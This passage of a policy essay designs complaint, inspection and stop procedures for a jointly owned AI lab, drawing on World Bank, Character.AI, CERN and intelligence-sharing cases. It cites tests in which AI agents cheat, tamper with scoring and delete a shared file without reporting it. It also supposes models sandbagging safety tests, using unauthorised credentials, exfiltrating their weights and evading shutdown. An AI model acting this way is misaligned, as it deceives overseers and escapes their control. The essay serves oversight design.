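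An earlier complaint arrived before the harm. In 1999 the Bank was preparing to help China move about 58,000 poor farmers to a part of Qinghai province that Tibetan and Mongol herders used. A Tibetan campaign group based abroad complained to the Panel before the move began. The Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies, and in 2000 China withdrew its request for the loan. The complaint could come early because outsiders knew of the plan and people living safely abroad could speak for those in Qinghai. However, China said it would pay for the project itself, much as India had done with the dam. A government that disliked a delay at a shared AI lab might likewise continue the work in its own country.

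Complaining to the Panel can be dangerous. Devex's *World Bank project complaints plagued by fear of reprisal* describes people who lodge complaints despite threats and intimidation, and the Panel issued guidelines on retaliation in 2016. A council that wanted a similar panel for its lab could copy much of the Bank's design, including the rule that members serve one five-year term and may not work for the Bank afterwards. Bradlow and Hunter also want to keep three members because they think three people can withstand pressure better than one.

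The lab's panel would have to drop the rule on residence, since a model could harm people in any country, including countries with no seat on the council. The panel also shouldn't expect complainants to say which decision harmed them, since they could rarely trace the harm to a particular decision.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had released a product that made children dependent on it, and that the character had continued the relationship after her son wrote about suicide.

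By the time Garcia sued, the harm was obvious and the saved conversations pointed to its source, so the case passed Dai's test for monitoring that victims can do with little effort. But before her son's death, his parents had seen only that he was becoming withdrawn and spending too much time on his phone. The conversations that would have alarmed them were on his account and the company's computers.

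Families also could not easily learn about each other's cases. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who also used Character.AI, had died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her family did not sue until September 2025. The company announced new protections for minors around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, and in October 2025 it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That was 20 months after Setzer's death and almost two years after Peralta's. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the service had caused the deaths.

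A complaints office could have helped earlier only if it had accepted weak evidence. One parent's report that a child talks to a chatbot all night doesn't prove harm and looks like an ordinary worry about a teenager, but forty such reports about one product would justify examining the company's records. The office would need to keep all complaints together, including the ones it doesn't pursue, and have access to the lab's logs to check whether the same thing was happening to users who hadn't complained. Families should be able to get a copy of the conversations quickly.

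Garcia could also sue the company, which let her seek damages and demand internal documents. If a treaty gave the lab immunity, a parent in her position might be unable to do either. The lab's founding agreement should waive immunity for claims by members of the public, or create a tribunal that can award compensation and order the lab to produce records. Otherwise a bereaved parent would depend on the goodwill of the governments that own the product.

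Lawsuits still work best against harm that falls on identifiable people and leaves the rest of society able to respond. Garcia's complaint may have protected other children. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the survivors could bring a complaint with equally strong evidence, but it would do much less good.

### Physicists and the end of the world

Outside experts can object to a danger before it hurts anyone. CERN, which several proposals for a joint AI lab take as their model, received such complaints about the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. The complainants feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

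Walter Wagner, an American with a background in physics and radiation safety, had raised similar fears in 1999 about a smaller collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the new machine. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, was among the critics who went to the European Court of Human Rights that August. None of the three was a particle physicist by profession.

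CERN had already published a safety study in 2003. It then set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group, whose five physicists reported in June 2008. They argued mainly that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years at energies comparable to or higher than the collider's. They calculated that these collisions on the Earth alone were already equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's entire experimental programmes, and they had not destroyed the planet.

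This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might fly straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a few of the black holes could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Steven Giddings, an American physicist, and Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the safety group, addressed this with a separate calculation about white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes could consume the Earth soon enough to matter, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see are very old. Most physicists also expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

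The courts never held a trial on the physics. The European court refused to order an emergency halt. The court in Hawaii dismissed Wagner and Sancho's case in September 2008 because the American contribution to the collider was too small to require a US environmental review. In 2010 an appeals court held that they had not shown a credible threat of harm, and added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council and didn't control the machine. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint the same year. It held that a complainant must explain how the experiment could cause the feared harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth.

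In effect, physicists decided the question. Four of the five members of the safety group worked at CERN. A committee of outside scientists who advise CERN's council reviewed the group's report, but the reviewers came from the same field, and many people in that field had waited years for the collider's results. If the physicists had been wrong, the complainants would have had no competent body to turn to that had no stake in whether the collider ran.

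That is less troubling than it sounds, because CERN didn't control the evidence. Any astronomer could check the age of a white dwarf, and any physicist could look for a mistake in the published calculation. Physicists also had their own lives at stake. The complaints improved the public case for safety because CERN had to answer the objection about slow black holes in detail, and its answer holds up well.

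Independent reviewers are useful even when everyone is honest, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued about the collider in a 2010 paper. Suppose, for illustration, that a team puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains an error, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the team's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a second team that looks for mistakes can do more good than a more precise estimate from the first.

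On 19 September 2008, nine days after CERN first sent beams around the collider, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets gave way. Several tonnes of helium escaped with enough force to damage dozens of magnets, and the machine stayed shut for more than a year. The lawsuits had been about black holes, and only the people who built and tested the connections were placed to worry about a faulty one.

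An AI lab's safety case would probably resemble those connections more than the age of stars, because it would rest on test results, training records and the behaviour of a model that outsiders can't run. If the lab's own researchers judged a complaint, other experts couldn't independently check their answer.

### What outsiders can measure

Experts can do much more once they have the model. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave in the company's safety tests. It covers 17 sets of tests and has reports on 78 models. One set measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work.

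*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests AI agents for cheating. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

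The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tests can't confidently distinguish it from its nearest competitors, though they do distinguish it from a model that cheats more than half the time. No company could have produced this comparison as credibly, because each has an interest in its own ranking. A council could use such a comparison to ask why its model cheats ten times as often as somebody else's.

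Such tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, there is only about a 12% chance of seeing it in 125 runs. A lab with logs of 10,000 runs would almost certainly have a record of it. Cheating can also distort other tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and points out that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test.

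Gray Swan tests each model when it comes out, too late to influence its training or the start of its internal use. Experts would also need access to records to learn how the lab stored the weights or whether it shortened its own tests.

Outside experts have interests too. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model has the best score for cheating. This isn't evidence that anyone adjusted the results, and Gray Swan publishes its data. It has good reason to keep the test questions private, since models could otherwise learn the answers in training, but this makes the scores harder for others to reproduce. A council could have a second group run its own tests to see whether the ranking holds.

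Outside experts could give an early warning only if the lab let several groups of them test a model before release, and preferably before its own staff start to rely on it. These groups need written permission to attack the model, so that the lab can't threaten them with legal action if they succeed. They should be free to tell the council what they find without the director's approval, and to publish it after a fixed delay unless publication would help someone cause harm. A judge or committee outside the lab should decide whether that exception applies.

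An expert with no access, such as Wagner in 2008, should still get a written answer to any objection that describes a specific way for harm to happen. Some of the people writing the answer should have nothing to gain from the project going ahead. Machine-learning researchers at universities may hope for jobs or computing time at the lab, so the council may have to recruit some reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as computer security and statistics.

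### Governments that know but won't tell

Governments may become victims without noticing, as Australia did when an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal. But some can also find out what others are hiding. An intelligence service might spot an undeclared data centre in satellite images, intercept a message about a failed safety test, or discover a stolen copy of the lab's weights for sale. It might not tell the inspectors what it found.

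In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain why governments often keep such knowledge to themselves. A government that exposes a rival's violation gains what they call an incrimination benefit, but it also risks revealing how it found out. The rival can then change its codes, move its equipment or arrest the informant, and the government loses a source that may have taken years to develop. They call this loss an adaptation cost. In 1978, for instance, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help mobilise other countries, but they kept quiet.

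A government could publish its conclusion without the sensitive details. Other governments would have little reason to believe it, since they couldn't check the evidence and the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. Sharing everything with a few close allies protects the source better, but those allies may not be the governments whose votes the accuser needs.

An international organisation that can keep secrets can let a government make a complaint without publicly revealing its source. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault. The government briefs a few vetted officials, who store the material securely and check it against other information. If the organisation has inspectors, it can send them too. It then publishes its conclusion and anything the inspectors found. The organisation also needs a reputation for fair technical judgement, because the other members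 have to trust a conclusion whose basis they can't fully see.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees the same division of labour in arms control. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first hint of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go on site and confirm or disprove it. In early 1993 the United States showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ten years later, the IAEA examined documents that the United States had passed on, which supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and reported that they were forgeries.

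There is also statistical evidence. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) used new data on what governments had disclosed to the IAEA and found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. However, they link the agency's reforms to the end of the Cold War, which also changed which countries wanted nuclear weapons and who was willing to report them. The increase in sharing follows more directly from the theory than the fall in suspected facilities does.

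A perfectly secure system for storing confidential information still contains only what governments choose to share. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report on rivals and to protect themselves and their friends. If a jointly owned lab breaks the rules, a government that knows about it may have helped to found the lab and may hope to use its products, which could give it a reason to withhold the information.

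These invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a government gains 10 by exposing a violation but loses 40 if its source is revealed. Going public would reveal the source and leave the government 30 worse off, so it stays silent. If it can tell an organisation that has only a 10% chance of leaking the source, its expected loss falls to 4, and it gains 6 on balance by speaking. Now suppose the government is also an owner of the lab and would lose 12 if an investigation delayed the next model. Speaking would then leave it 2 worse off even if the organisation never leaked anything, so better security wouldn't give it a reason to speak.

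Members would still have reasons to inform on one another. A government that learned that the host country was passing the lab's weights to its own companies would want the others to know. A member that expected little benefit from the next model and feared an accident would also have reason to report problems. But if all ten governments wanted a model quickly and several knew the director had cut the safety tests, the theory predicts they would stay silent. The inspectors would hear more about members cheating each other than about risks that all the members had chosen to tolerate.

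Members might also keep quiet for a more respectable reason, which is that publicity could do harm. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken international rules by showing how common violations are and making other states feel more threatened. A member might fear that news of a reckless training run would persuade countries outside the partnership to speed up their own programmes. The member could tell the inspectors in confidence if the council could correct the problem without announcing it.

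Governments outside the partnership have no stake in the lab's success, so they may be more willing to expose the lab. They may also want to slow it down, and could exaggerate or invent a danger to do so. If a rival learned about a skipped test by breaking into the lab's network, reporting it would reveal the break-in and the lab would fix the vulnerability, so the rival might stay silent to keep its access. It is most likely to speak up when the danger threatens its own territory and it can't protect itself otherwise.

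The inspectorate should accept tips from rival governments as well as from members. It would need much less effort to check a tip than a nuclear agency does, because its staff are already inside the building and can open the relevant records. A few officials should receive tips in person and keep any documents off the lab's network, which many intelligence services will be trying to break into. Carnegie and Carson note that small bodies with a narrow purpose tend to keep secrets better than large ones.

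This kind of secrecy conflicts with the rule that all ten governments should learn of a staff member's report at the same time. A government would not share its intelligence if it knew that nine others would receive it within the hour. The inspectorate could instead treat a government's tip as a reason to inspect, and send every member what the inspection found. If the inspection found nothing, the members might never learn that there had been a tip. To prevent abuse, an outside judge with the necessary clearance should be able to see all the tips, including those the inspectors decided not to pursue.

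## Deciding which reports to believe and who must act

An engineer tells the reporting office that a new model hides some of its abilities during safety tests. The lab's director replies that the engineer has misread the results. Most ministers on the council couldn't tell who was right even after studying both statements for a week, yet they have to decide whether work on the model continues. They can more easily judge whether the engineer has a reason to mislead them and whether a lie would be likely to succeed.

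### A model of whom to believe

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. An agency wants to replace an existing policy. The principal, who has the last word, knows what the existing policy does but not what the new one would do. A complainant knows both. The model has five steps:

1. The agency makes its proposal, and the complainant learns exactly what it would do.
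2. The complainant tells the principal that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for the principal than the existing policy. This may be a lie.
3. With probability v, a third party (the verifier) reveals the truth. A complainant who has lied then pays a penalty, t. If the verifier reveals nothing, the liar pays nothing.
4. The principal can pay to monitor the agency directly and learn the truth that way.
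5. The principal accepts the proposal or keeps the existing policy.

The lab might have a policy of keeping a new model switched off and be considering a proposal to let staff use it for research. A complainant who considers lying has to weigh the gain against the expected penalty, which is the penalty (t) times the chance of verification (v). With an illustrative penalty of 50 and a 20% chance of verification, the expected penalty is 10, so lying is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 10.

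Lupia and McCubbins give an example in which policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. The principal's ideal is 0.5, the existing policy is 0.2, and the agency proposes its own ideal, 0.1. The principal thinks the proposal could be anywhere on the line. A random point is on average 0.25 from the principal's ideal, which is closer than the existing policy at 0.3, so the principal accepts the proposal and ends up with a policy 0.4 away.

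Adding a complainant doesn't necessarily help. In the example, the complainant secretly wants 0.1 too, but the principal thinks there is an 80% chance that the two of them want the same thing. With no expected penalty for lying, the complainant calls the proposal "better" and the principal accepts it. An expected penalty of 0.1 cancels the whole gain from lying, so the complainant admits that the proposal is "worse" and the principal keeps the existing policy.

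### Four conditions for learning

In the model, four things help a principal learn from a complainant. One is an expected penalty for lying, but it rules out only small lies. In a dispute over an AI model worth billions, few penalties would be large enough to deter lying.

Actions that take effort or resources also help, because people take them only if they expect the result to be worth it. In the model, the agency must use resources to make its proposal, so the principal can infer that the change isn't trivial. Bawn applies the same reasoning to complainants, who are more credible if complaining takes effort or resources.

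The principal can also learn from a complainant who shares its preferences, since that complainant gains nothing by misleading it. Verification helps because it may reveal the truth and because the prospect of it discourages lying. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if none holds, the principal learns nothing from complaints. If direct monitoring is also too expensive, the principal has in effect given up control of the agent.

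Some of the model's assumptions fit a jointly owned lab badly. The model needs a proposal that the principal can accept or reject, so it suits a hold point better than a quiet lapse in security that nobody proposed. It treats the complainant as fully informed and therefore never honestly mistaken. It also treats the legislature as one person with one set of preferences. Ten governments may disagree about whether a faster, riskier lab is better, so a complainant who shares the aims of three of them may look untrustworthy to the other seven. The inspectorate can reduce this problem by reporting its findings separately from its recommendations, because governments that want different things can still agree that a test lasted one week instead of three.

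### An employee, a rival, a campaigner and a government

An employee who reports a danger may be risking a career, and taking that risk is evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested, so it is hard to doubt that he meant his warning, though he could still have been wrong. Protecting staff from retaliation reduces the risk of reporting, which makes a report weaker evidence of conviction. The protection still seems worthwhile, because more people will come forward and the inspectors can check what they say against the lab's records.

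Employees' goals may differ somewhat from the council's. Bawn points out that the groups affected by a regulator's decisions usually hold more extreme views than the legislature or the agency, which both have to balance several interests. But an engineer who wants to end all large training runs can still report accurately that a test was skipped.

A rival lab gains from any delay to the joint lab, whether or not the danger is real. Cameron and Gordon analyse a similar case, in which a challenger wants an incumbent's seat. Voters should ignore the challenger's unsupported accusation, because the challenger would make it even if it were false, but they can learn a lot from evidence that is easy to check. A rival that calls the joint lab's model dangerous should therefore hand over the inputs that make it misbehave, so that inspectors can try them. The rival will withhold results that favour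 the joint lab, but the joint lab can submit those itself. In Cameron and Gordon's model, voters then get all the available evidence, because each side publishes whatever helps it.

A campaign group that opposes all frontier AI would object to a careful training run as loudly as to a reckless one, so the council learns little from its objection. Its silence could be more informative. Cameron and Gordon give the example of civil engineers, who always want more infrastructure spending, so a voter might take their silence as good news. At a secretive lab, though, the group may be silent because it doesn't know about the run. Groups that expect to deal with the council again have a reputation to protect. Lupia and McCubbins note that lobbyists who mislead a legislator may not get another meeting.

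A member government with its own AI companies is the hardest of the four to judge. It may want the joint lab to go slowly so that its companies can catch up, or quickly so that they can use the results, and the other nine governments may not know which. It risks little by accusing the lab, and the council has few ways to punish a government for lying, so the council has to rely on verifying the government's claims.

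Lupia and McCubbins suggest using competition between adversaries to verify claims. Suppose a government whose companies would benefit from a delay says that test results are missing. The council can ask the government most in favor of the model to send an expert with the inspectors. If that expert can't find the results either, ministers can believe the claim without understanding the test.

### Lies and honest mistakes

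Lupia and McCubbins assume that "if a statement is not true, it is a lie." This is harmless in a theoretical model where the complainant knows the truth, but it would be a bad rule for a lab. When an engineer who judges risk well reports a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, the model will turn out to be safe four times in five. If the lab punished every report that inspectors couldn't confirm, the engineer would have good reason to keep quiet, and the council wouldn't hear about the one model in five that is dangerous.

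The lab should therefore punish only people who knew their report was false, such as someone who forged a log or described a test that never took place. This weakens deterrence, because intent is harder to prove than error. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors can disprove half of all lies but can prove intent in only a tenth of the lies they disprove. A penalty of 100 for any false report would deter lies worth up to 50 to the liar, but only those worth up to 5 if the penalty required proof of intent.

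For employees the loss is probably acceptable, since the inspectors will check the facts anyway. Companies and governments have the resources to check their claims before making them, so the council could hold them to a higher standard. A company or government that repeatedly makes careless accusations might lose its right to an urgent inspection, though the office should still read its reports.

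### How far one alarm should change a minister's mind

When real dangers are rare, even an honest and well-informed complainant will often be wrong. Take 1,000 decisions at the lab, and assume for illustration that 2% of them are dangerous. An employee raises the alarm in 60% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 5% of the others. That gives 12 alarms from the 20 dangerous decisions and 49 from the 980 safe ones. Since 12 of the 61 alarms are real, a minister who hears one should put the chance of danger at about 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

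(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

The alarm is probably false, but it raises the probability of danger from 2% to 20%. Whether to act depends on how much loss the action itself would cause. Suppose an inspection causes a loss of 4, a two-week stop a loss of 30 and an undetected danger a loss of 100, and that either measure would prevent the harm from the danger. At 2%, the expected loss from the danger is 2, which doesn't justify an inspection. At 20%, it is 20, which justifies an inspection but not a stop. If the harm were far larger or impossible to undo, the same alarm could justify stopping at once.

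If a second, equally reliable employee examines the model independently and also raises the alarm, the chance of danger rises to about 75%, because a second alarm would occur in about 7 of the 12 real cases and about 2.5 of the 49 false ones. If the second employee examined the model and saw no danger, the chance would fall to about 9%.

The jump to 75% depends on the two employees making their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same test result, a faulty test will mislead them both. The second alarm will sound whenever the first does, so the chance of danger stays at 20%. Many cases will fall in between. If the second employee copies the first one's report half the time and otherwise judges independently, two alarms raise the chance to only about 27%. Before the office counts reports, it should ask each complainant how they know and trace the answers back to the original record,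 because three governments and a newspaper may all be relying on one leaked memo.

A complainant can also raise the alarm too readily. Cameron and Gordon describe research by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on appeals judges whose dissents act as alarms for the Supreme Court. A judge whose views are too extreme may dissent so often that the Court ignores the dissents. In the lab example, an employee who raises the alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones would catch 18 of the 20 dangers but also raise 294 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm is real would be under 6%.

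### When the council hears about only one kind of mistake

The lab can err by going ahead when it should wait or by waiting when it should go ahead. In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) found that when outside information is lopsided, the principal's rules for stepping in become lopsided too, and the agency's decisions become biased and inconsistent. In *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (1996), they reached a similar conclusion for cases where signals are coarse and oversight tools are simple relative to the complexity of what the agency regulates. Their analysis implies that unlikely hazards will tend to get too much regulation and likely ones too little, even if nobody misjudges the probabilities.

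An alarm that is either on or off carries very little information, so the reporting office should also give the council an estimate of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it could happen.

Cameron and Gordon's model shows how an official's choices can be affected when one kind of mistake is more likely to be exposed than another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a director judges correctly 70% of the time whether to pause or proceed with an AI model. Companies waiting for the AI model expose 60% of needless pauses, but only 20% of reckless decisions to proceed become public. When the evidence favours a pause, pausing carries an 18% chance of a publicly exposed mistake (30% × 60%), and proceeding carries a 14% chance (70% × 20%). A director who cares only about reputation will therefore proceed, even though the AI model is probably unsafe.

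Some evidence suggests that officials behave like this. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A utility complains loudly if a commission is wrongly tough on it, but not if the commission is wrongly generous. This gives commissioners who worry about their reputation, perhaps because they will soon need another job, a reason to leave prices alone. Leaver found that longer terms of office were associated with more price reviews when utilities' costs were falling, and that each extra year was associated with household prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. The data didn't fit a theory in which utilities bribe regulators, which predicted fewer reviews under longer terms.

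Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, show that an interest group can win concessions just by threatening to raise an alarm, although lobbyists who act strategically can still help Congress oversee an agency. The council can weaken such threats by giving the director and inspectors long terms, and by requiring the same quality of evidence for a decision to proceed as for a decision to wait.

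### From a report to an inspection

The EU already has a formal way for experts' suspicions to lead to an official investigation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. Under the AI Act, the alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and the European Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. The detailed rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert. That should reduce false alarms, but an expert who alone has seen something must persuade colleagues before the AI Office receives an alert.

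The panel also shows that an alarm can formally exist before it works. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) reported the panel's appointment only in June 2026. For most of that year, the Commission seems to have had no experts to send alerts and only limited powers to check them. A joint lab shouldn't start large runs until both the experts and the investigative powers are in place.

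A duty officer in the inspectorate's reporting office at the lab should be available at all hours to receive reports. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a lab run by the US government, takes as its model the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. That system cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. The duty officer needs enough technical knowledge to tell an urgent report from a routine one, and needs specialists in model training, safety testing and computer security on call.

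The officer should first copy the test outputs and any other records the inspectorate doesn't already hold, before anyone at the lab knows what the report was about. Inspectors should then be able to read messages between the people who made the decision, question them, and run the disputed test again. They don't need the complainant's name for any of this.

If the facts are clear but experts disagree about what they mean, a small panel can decide. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the one the US nuclear regulator uses for professional disagreements. Three people review the case, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the complainant's chain of command. A representative can speak for a complainant who wants to stay anonymous, and the complainant can appeal.

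In the earlier example, one alarm put the chance of danger at 20%. If three equally reliable reviewers then examine the model independently and at least two see a danger, the chance rises to about 96%. If at least two see none, it falls to about 8%, which is still four times what it was before the alarm. The office should keep such a case open and look again if a similar report comes in. The reviewers should write down their opinions before discussing them, or the most confident of the three may in effect decide alone.

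### Who may order a stop

Inspectors may need days to check a report, and few existing rules specify who decides whether the work continues in the meantime. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system.

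Relying on **one inspector** is the fastest option. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated senior colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so could not fall under its influence. The person who asked for the halt would have to justify it, perhaps within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Similarly, anyone on the production line in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop it.

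An inspector with the power to stop work could use it for sabotage or to please a home government. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker alternative in which staff can only request a pause, but the review might take too long. Limiting how long a stop can last may be better protection. If each of 20 inspectors has, say, a 2% chance of ordering an unjustified stop in a given year, the lab can expect one every two and a half years. If each stop lasts one day, the lab would lose little time.

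The opposite failure is that nobody uses the power. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have stopped the escalator, but no particular rider was responsible for doing so. The lab should name one inspector on each shift who must decide whether to use the power and record the decision either way.

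In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. One government can evidently act quickly, but users in other countries also lost access, and outsiders had no good way to judge whether the order was necessary.

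The risk of abuse would be greater at a lab with ten owners, because each of them could stop the work. If each independently had a 10% chance of misusing that power in a given year, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Limiting each government to one 48-hour stop per year would make a stop more credible, because a government that used it would have none left that year, but four governments acting in turn could still hold up the lab for eight days. A right to demand an immediate inspection would give a worried government most of what it needs, and the inspector on duty could then decide whether to stop the work. The host country might cut off the lab's electricity whatever the agreement said.

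A vote by the whole council has the most legitimacy and is the hardest for one member to abuse, but it is slow and can easily end in deadlock. The outcome can also depend on which motion the council votes on. Suppose five governments want to stop a run, five want to continue, and any decision needs seven votes. A motion to stop the run would fail, so the run would continue. But if an inspector had already stopped it, a motion to resume would also fail, and the run would stay stopped.

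Requiring a vote to resume protects against a director with a few loyal supporters, but it lets four governments keep the lab closed until they get an unrelated concession. Hastings-Woodhouse would require simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and larger majorities for decisions that could be impossible to undo. On that basis, six votes could restart a paused test, while publishing the weights would take seven or more.

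The three powers work best in sequence. The inspector on duty could stop work for 24 hours. The head of the inspectorate could extend this to two weeks if two of the three reviewers agreed. After that, work would resume only if the council voted for it. A government that suspected the inspectors of bias could appeal the extension to the outside judge who already reviews complaints about them.

The lab has to be able to carry out a shutdown order safely, whoever gives it. Halting a training run is technically simple, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, but switching off a model that helps guard the lab's own network could leave the weights exposed. Perez compares such cases to chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and warns that a capable AI agent may also work around an attempt to stop it. The lab should therefore write and rehearse a shutdown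 procedure, with controls the system can't reach, for each system before using it. To restart, the team should have to show the council what it changed and why the reported danger no longer applies.

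## Checking whether a report can arrive before the harm is irreversible

A lab can handle a report well at every step and still stop too late, because each step takes time. The council can check for this by adding up five delays:

- **Noticing:** from the start of the dangerous activity until someone sees a sign of trouble.
- **Reporting:** until that person tells the reporting office.
- **Assessing:** until inspectors and reviewers have worked out what is happening.
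- **Deciding:** until somebody with the power to stop the work orders a stop.
- **Carrying out:** until the work has actually stopped.

The stop prevents the harm only if the sum is less than the time to the point of no return, after which stopping the lab no longer helps. That point often comes well before anyone is hurt. If a thief copies a model's weights in March and uses them in an attack in September, the point of no return was in March.

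### An internal deployment, day by day

As an example with invented figures, suppose the lab lets a new model write code on the lab's network from day 0, and staff gradually give it more permissions. Nobody at the lab knows that on day 60 the model will have enough access to copy its weights to a machine outside the lab. Once it does, switching off the lab's copy will not stop the outside copy.

| Delay | What happens | Length | Ends on |
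|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An engineer sees the model use a password that nobody gave it | 10 days | Day 10 |
| Reporting | The engineer hesitates, then writes to the reporting office | 14 days | Day 24 |
| Assessing | The office acknowledges the report on day 31, and the reviewers finish on day 52 | 28 days | Day 52 |
| Deciding | The council meets and votes to stop | 14 days | Day 66 |
| Carrying out | Staff shut the model down safely | 1 day | Day 67 |

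The lab stops a week too late to prevent irreversible harm, although nobody was especially slow. Two weeks is a short time for an employee to decide whether to risk their career by reporting, or for ten ministers to arrange a meeting.

If the office had acknowledged the report at once, the shutdown would have happened on day 60, which is still uncomfortably late. If the engineer had reported after two days instead of 14, it would have happened on day 55. A council vote within two days would also have saved 12 days, so protecting staff who report can save as much time as speeding up the vote.

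An interim stop changes the result much more. If the inspector on duty halts the model on day 26, two days after the report, the lab has 34 days to spare. The assessment and the vote can take as long as before, because the model is off. But if one inspector can stop work for only 24 hours, the reviewers have to support an extension by day 27, when they will have much weaker evidence than on day 52.

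If the alarm is false and the model stays off until the vote, the lab loses 40 days of use. In the earlier example of a single employee's alarm, about four alarms were false for each real one, so the lab would lose roughly 160 days to false alarms for each danger it stopped. That loss is worth accepting to prevent the theft of a frontier model, but not to prevent an embarrassing bug. Reviewers can reduce it by clearing obvious false alarms within days.

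In practice, the council would have to guess the point of no return. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere between day 20 and day 100, a stop on day 67 would be in time 41% of the time and a stop on day 26 about 93% of the time. Planning around typical delays would also be a mistake, because if each of the five steps finishes on schedule 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so only 59% of the time.

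### Published weights, stolen weights and a faulty product

Publishing a model's weights becomes irreversible once strangers have downloaded them, because the lab can't recall the copies. All five delays must therefore end before publication. In the example, the steps after noticing take 57 days. If staff learn of the plan 30 days before publication and an engineer sees the danger immediately, the stop still comes 27 days too late. A later report can only warn potential victims and influence what the lab does with its next model.

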